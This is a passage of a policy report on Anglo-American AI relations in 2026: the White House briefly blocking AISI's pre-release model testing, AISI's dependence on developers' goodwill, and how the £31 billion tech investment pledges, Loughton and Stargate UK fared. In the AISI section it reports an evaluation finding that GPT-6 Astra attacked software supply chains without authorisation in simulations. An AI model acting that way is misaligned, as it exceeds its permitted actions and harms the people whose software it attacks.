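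Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) summarised the American aim as securing US systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws gives its first users a head start, and American agencies would want to repair their own systems before more people had it. But the senior official who spoke to Politico also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", which would apply equally to a harmless model.

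The official also said that having American agencies review models first is "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is consistent with the policy if American agencies had already finished reviewing the model. In that case the policy delays British testing but does not forbid it, although a delay of a few weeks can leave no time for testing before a launch.

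It is less clear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and in its launch announcement Anthropic mentioned working with the US government to widen access to "domestic and international partners". The company declined to comment, and it may have had its own reasons for the decision.

Britain responded mildly. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. It said AISI was still working closely with industry and pointed to the GPT-6 Astra test. AISI still published critical findings, though, reporting on 28 September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

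On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan, by then AI minister, said AISI would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Neither government appears to have explained the change.

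*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The actual interruption was probably longer, since AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published.

### Access that rests on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It has long depended on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 it became clear that it also depends on the White House's goodwill, and the suspended Technology Prosperity Deal did not help.

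CAISI was also badly placed to take AISI's side. Around April, Lutnick invited Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help run CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. If that is right, Cairncross, whose office wanted models kept from AISI, was also helping to run AISI's American partner. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which would bring CAISI even closer to Cairncross's office.

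Even before Politico's story, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected worse to come. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". The quick reversal is some evidence against him, but he was predicting years ahead. AISI also has something to offer the US, since American evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more capacity overall than CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on such strengths, for instance by supporting British companies that test AI, so that less depends on early access to models.

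The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued instead that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could probably require a test before a company sells a model in Britain. Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to a set of American organisations. If the US government ordered a company not to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company might launch later in Britain or not at all. A law would work best where a developer's reluctance was the only obstacle, but reluctance was not the main problem in September.

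AISI has also been strengthening its ties with other countries. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian AI Safety Institute to share information on frontier models, research findings and good practice in testing, and possibly to exchange staff (the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's story, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. It includes coordinated evaluations and sharing sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence network, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand (the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Its terms on testing and information sharing are closer to those of the 2024 US–UK memorandum than the Technology Prosperity Deal's are. But neither Australia nor Canada can give AISI access to an unreleased model from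 OpenAI or Anthropic.

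## The investment pledges and what became of them

An investment pledge is a company's public statement that it will spend a sum. A government can announce the pledge but cannot enforce it. Public spending is easier to track because Parliament approves the money and the National Audit Office can check where it went. The government told the Guardian that the figures for the September 2025 pledges came from the companies and that it could not audit them, according to Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, a summary of the newspaper's investigation.

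The pledges are not part of the memorandum, so Washington did not cancel any of them when it suspended the deal in December 2025. The two best-known projects have since had problems unrelated to the suspension, mainly with electricity.

### What Britain wanted from the companies

In January 2025, Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan set a target of expanding the public AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. It also proposed AI Growth Zones, because planning permission and grid connections were holding developers back. In July, officials estimated that Britain would need at least six gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030.

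Taxpayers would fund the research computers, but private companies would have to build most of the rest. For example, the Lanarkshire growth zone in Scotland, which Starmer announced in January 2026, combined £5 million of state money with £8.2 billion of private investment, according to Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'*.

Ministers had also signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, the Canadian AI company Cohere in June and OpenAI in July. These were voluntary and dealt largely with using AI in public services, though OpenAI's also covered possible investment in data centres.

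### What the £31 billion contains

The UK government listed the pledges company by company, and they add up to about £31.4 billion.

| Company | Pledge | Period | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | 2025 to 2028 | Half for data centres and other capital spending, half for running its British operations |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years | Data centres, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
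| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Not given | Data centre capacity and operations, partly in Scotland |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | To 2030 | Its British business, including new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Not given | Compute, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £0.5 billion | Not given | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Two years | A larger London headquarters and more staff |

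Microsoft accounts for 70% of the total. It said in its announcement that half of its money would support "ongoing operations", which include its 6,000 British employees. So about £11 billion, more than a third of the headline figure, is Microsoft's running costs, much of which it would have paid anyway. Without those costs and the Salesforce pledge, about £19 billion remains. That is roughly the most that could have gone into data centres and their equipment, and it still includes Google's research.

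The government credited the whole £31 billion to American companies, but AI Pathfinder is British.

It is hard to work out how much of the money was new. Salesforce was extending a commitment from 2023. Google had announced its Waltham Cross data centre in January 2024, so it had already largely paid for the building it opened in September 2025. Microsoft's four-year spending period had already begun in January 2025 and overlapped with a £2.5 billion pledge from late 2023. CoreWeave's £1.5 billion does look like an addition to its earlier £1 billion.

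Much of the money will also leave Britain quickly. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out computing power, and CoreWeave, an American company in the same business, have both indicated that a large part of their investment will be spent on Nvidia chips, according to Briefly. The chips count as investment in Britain because they are installed in British buildings, but most of the purchase price goes to Nvidia.

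Several large sums are outside the £31 billion. The government mentioned them separately:

- Oracle reaffirmed a $5 billion investment over five years.
- Amazon had an existing £8 billion plan for data centres.
- Blackstone projected £10 billion for a data centre campus in Northumberland.

Nvidia's plan to install 120,000 of its chips in Britain with partner companies had no stated monetary value. By the end of the state visit, the government was advertising £150 billion of American investment across all industries, £90 billion of it from Blackstone over a decade.

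### The supercomputer at Loughton

The government's flagship project was a data centre at Loughton in Essex, which Nscale pledged £2 billion to build. Microsoft would rent it for what both companies called Britain's largest AI supercomputer. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that the plan was for 23,040 Nvidia chips by early 2027, with 50 megawatts of capacity at first and possibly 90 later. Even 90 megawatts would be only 1.5% of the six gigawatts that officials wanted by 2030.

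A Guardian investigation found that the site was still a scaffolding yard and that another company owned it, although Nscale had said publicly that it had bought the land. The government had also announced a signed £1.9 billion contract with Nscale that did not exist, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*.

Electricity was a bigger obstacle. Nscale had expected a grid connection by the end of 2026 but was told to wait until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October 2026 that it had pulled out, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was still committed to Loughton and looking for other sources of power.

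A year earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told reporters that the company had already contracted or bought the electricity for its new data centres, and that "we will be good for every cent of this investment" (Fortune, 2025). His assurance about electricity evidently did not cover Loughton, where Microsoft was going to be a tenant.

Microsoft said its decision concerned "a single site", and it has not publicly reduced its £22 billion pledge. The company could still spend the full amount without building the supercomputer that ministers advertised. It has described its new data centres in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales, as nearly complete.

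The queue for grid connections is a national problem. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that the capacity promised to future users rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80 of those gigawatts. Britain's peak demand is less than half of 125 gigawatts, so developers cannot be planning to build all of this. To discourage speculative applications, Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, refundable on connection. A 50-megawatt project would pay roughly £12 million to £36 million.

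### The other data centres and Nvidia's chips

Google's Waltham Cross data centre is the clearest success, though it was already finished when the government announced the pledge. CoreWeave's main project, with the Scottish company DataVita, is harder to judge. DataVita already has a data centre in Lanarkshire, but the £8.2 billion growth zone there faces a dispute over its power supply. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that the Guardian found the developers had misrepresented how they would power the site.

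Nobody appears to have published how many of Nvidia's 120,000 chips have arrived. Nscale was to install up to 60,000 of them, with about 23,000 planned for Loughton and up to 31,000 for Stargate UK. Nearly all of Nscale's share therefore depended on two projects that have since stalled.

### Stargate UK

Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres, began in the United States with a promise of $500 billion. The British version was far smaller. OpenAI would use Nvidia chips in Nscale's data centres, starting with up to 8,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and perhaps rising to 31,000, according to DIGIT. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said only that it would "explore" taking the first 8,000. The expected sites included Cobalt Park near Newcastle and Blyth in Northumberland, in the new North East AI Growth Zone.

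On 9 April 2026, nine days after that first quarter ended, OpenAI said it was pausing the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes its statement that it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. The company has not announced a cancellation, though some later reports, including BNN Bloomberg's, say it "withdrew". It repeated the April statement in July but has given no date for resuming, and there is no sign of building work, so the project is in practice shelved.

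OpenAI's reasons explain only part of the pause. British industry was already paying some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world when OpenAI announced the project. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified the regulatory problem as copyright, but copyright rules matter most to a company deciding where to train its models, and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK mainly as a way to run existing models in Britain. Bloomberg connected the pause to OpenAI's efforts to cut its spending plans before a stock market listing, which fits the timing better.

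There is also evidence that the project never got far. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited Cobalt Park before the announcement. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) summarises the story, and *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives a fuller account. People familiar with the preparations told the Guardian that the government had hurriedly brought Nscale and OpenAI together before Trump's visit because it needed a big announcement. These anonymous sources may have wanted to shift the blame to ministers, but their account is supported by official records, which show no meeting between either company and the local authorities in North Tyneside. Nvidia first met the regional authority in February 2026, five months after the announcement. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had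 been to the area.

The Conservative shadow science minister, Ben Spencer, blamed the government for the pause, saying that Labour had courted "big tech headlines" and neglected start-ups and the conditions that attract investment, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). The technology department replied that it was still working with OpenAI to increase Britain's computing capacity. OpenAI said it would keep its promises on AI in public services, according to *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation*.

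The government named OpenAI among the companies behind the £31 billion but gave no sum for OpenAI or for Stargate UK. TechRadar's headline about a "£31 billion Stargate UK project" is therefore wrong, and the pause does not reduce the itemised total.

The figure given for the North East zone is £30 billion of "potential" investment. The Guardian found that £20 billion of this was purely hypothetical. The other £10 billion is for Blackstone's campus, which the company was planning before the area became a growth zone. Blackstone said the new status should speed up the work, so the zone may still get a large data centre without OpenAI.

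### Objections from people who live nearby

Local campaigns against data centres have grown along with the plans to build them. One of the largest opposes a £13.8 billion data centre in Devon, which is not among the pledges of September 2025. Stan (2026), in *Council backed Devon AI datacentre before it went public*, reports that a local council supported the scheme a year before residents heard of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026), the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that ministers and senior officials working on the growth zones had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental groups. The government replied that it welcomed environmental groups' views and that data centres should benefit the communities around them.

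The objection with the most evidence is about power, as Loughton shows. A large data centre competes with housing and factories for grid capacity, and the connection queue is already far too long. Ofgem's fee would remove some speculative projects from the queue, but it would not add power lines.

How much water a data centre uses depends on its cooling design. Data centres that cool their chips by evaporating water can use a great deal, which matters in the dry south-east of England. Many newer ones circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and need much less, although they may use more electricity to get rid of the heat.

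The critics' concern about permanent jobs has some basis. Nscale expected 250 of them at Loughton, or one for every £8 million of investment. Supporters answer that most of the benefit comes from construction and from the businesses that use the computing power. Google, for instance, projected that its investment would create 8,250 jobs a year at British companies, though outsiders could hardly check that figure.

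In *The Guardian's data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, O'Malley (2026) argues that many of the newspaper's claims about data centres are roughly true but lack context. That is a reasonable complaint about some of the numbers, but it does not address the objections of residents who learned of a project a year after their council did. Burnham's government has sided with the developers. Its growth minister said in November that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

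### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres abroad. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). His one example was a company that wanted to build in Finland. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found no such policy in the White House's releases that day.

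The threat is hard to reconcile with the Technology Prosperity Deal's aim of promoting American AI abroad. If Trump carried it out, he would penalise Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave for doing what his administration had celebrated fourteen months earlier.

A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Democrats won control of Congress that month. Its effect in Britain would also depend on whether renting a data centre counted as building one. Google owns its data centre at Waltham Cross, whereas Microsoft planned to rent the one at Loughton. A tax that exempted rented space could send more business to Nscale. For now the main risk is that companies with unfinished British projects will wait to see what Trump does.

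### Does it matter who owns the data centres?

Critics of the pledges say that American-owned data centres make Britain more dependent on the United States even when they are in Britain. Kirkwood writes that Starmer's government relied largely on American investment for its AI plans, and questions what Britain gains from the deal. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the pledges "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley" in September 2025 and joined Nscale's board six months later.

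Supporters reply that Britain is short of compute, and that having it nearby matters more than who owns it. They also point to British companies in the supply chain, including Arm. Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, said that with projects like Stargate UK, the country could be "makers, not takers" of the technology.

The two sides often mean different things by "sovereign". Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes sovereign compute as systems that let an organisation process sensitive data within national borders. This definition is about location, which matters to a hospital or ministry that must keep its records in the country. Location is separate from ownership, which determines who takes the profits and chooses the customers. It is also separate from legal control, because a government can give orders to its own companies wherever their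 machines are. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities with a warrant can make an American company hand over data it holds abroad.

Stargate UK would have passed the test of location and partly passed the test of ownership. Nscale is British, but it is backed by Nvidia, plans to list its shares in New York and gets much of its contracted revenue from Microsoft and Anthropic. The project would have done worst on legal control, because the models belonged to OpenAI and the US government could have restricted them, as it did Anthropic's in June 2026. A British department could then have been left with working chips but no OpenAI model to run on them.

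The Action Plan defined "sovereign" compute more strictly, as compute that the public sector owns or allocates, and called privately owned capacity in Britain "domestic". By that definition, neither Stargate UK nor Loughton was sovereign, although Starmer described Loughton that way.

The critics are therefore right about the label, and OpenAI's pause showed how easily one American company could drop a project that ministers had presented as national infrastructure. Domestic capacity still has some value as insurance, because Nscale could run other models on the same chips, including ones anyone can download. However, British ownership did not save the Loughton project, which lacked a grid connection. The country's best example of sovereign compute is Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025. Its chips also come from Nvidia, but the government decides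 who uses them. It has about 5,400 chips, less than a quarter of the number Nscale planned for Loughton.
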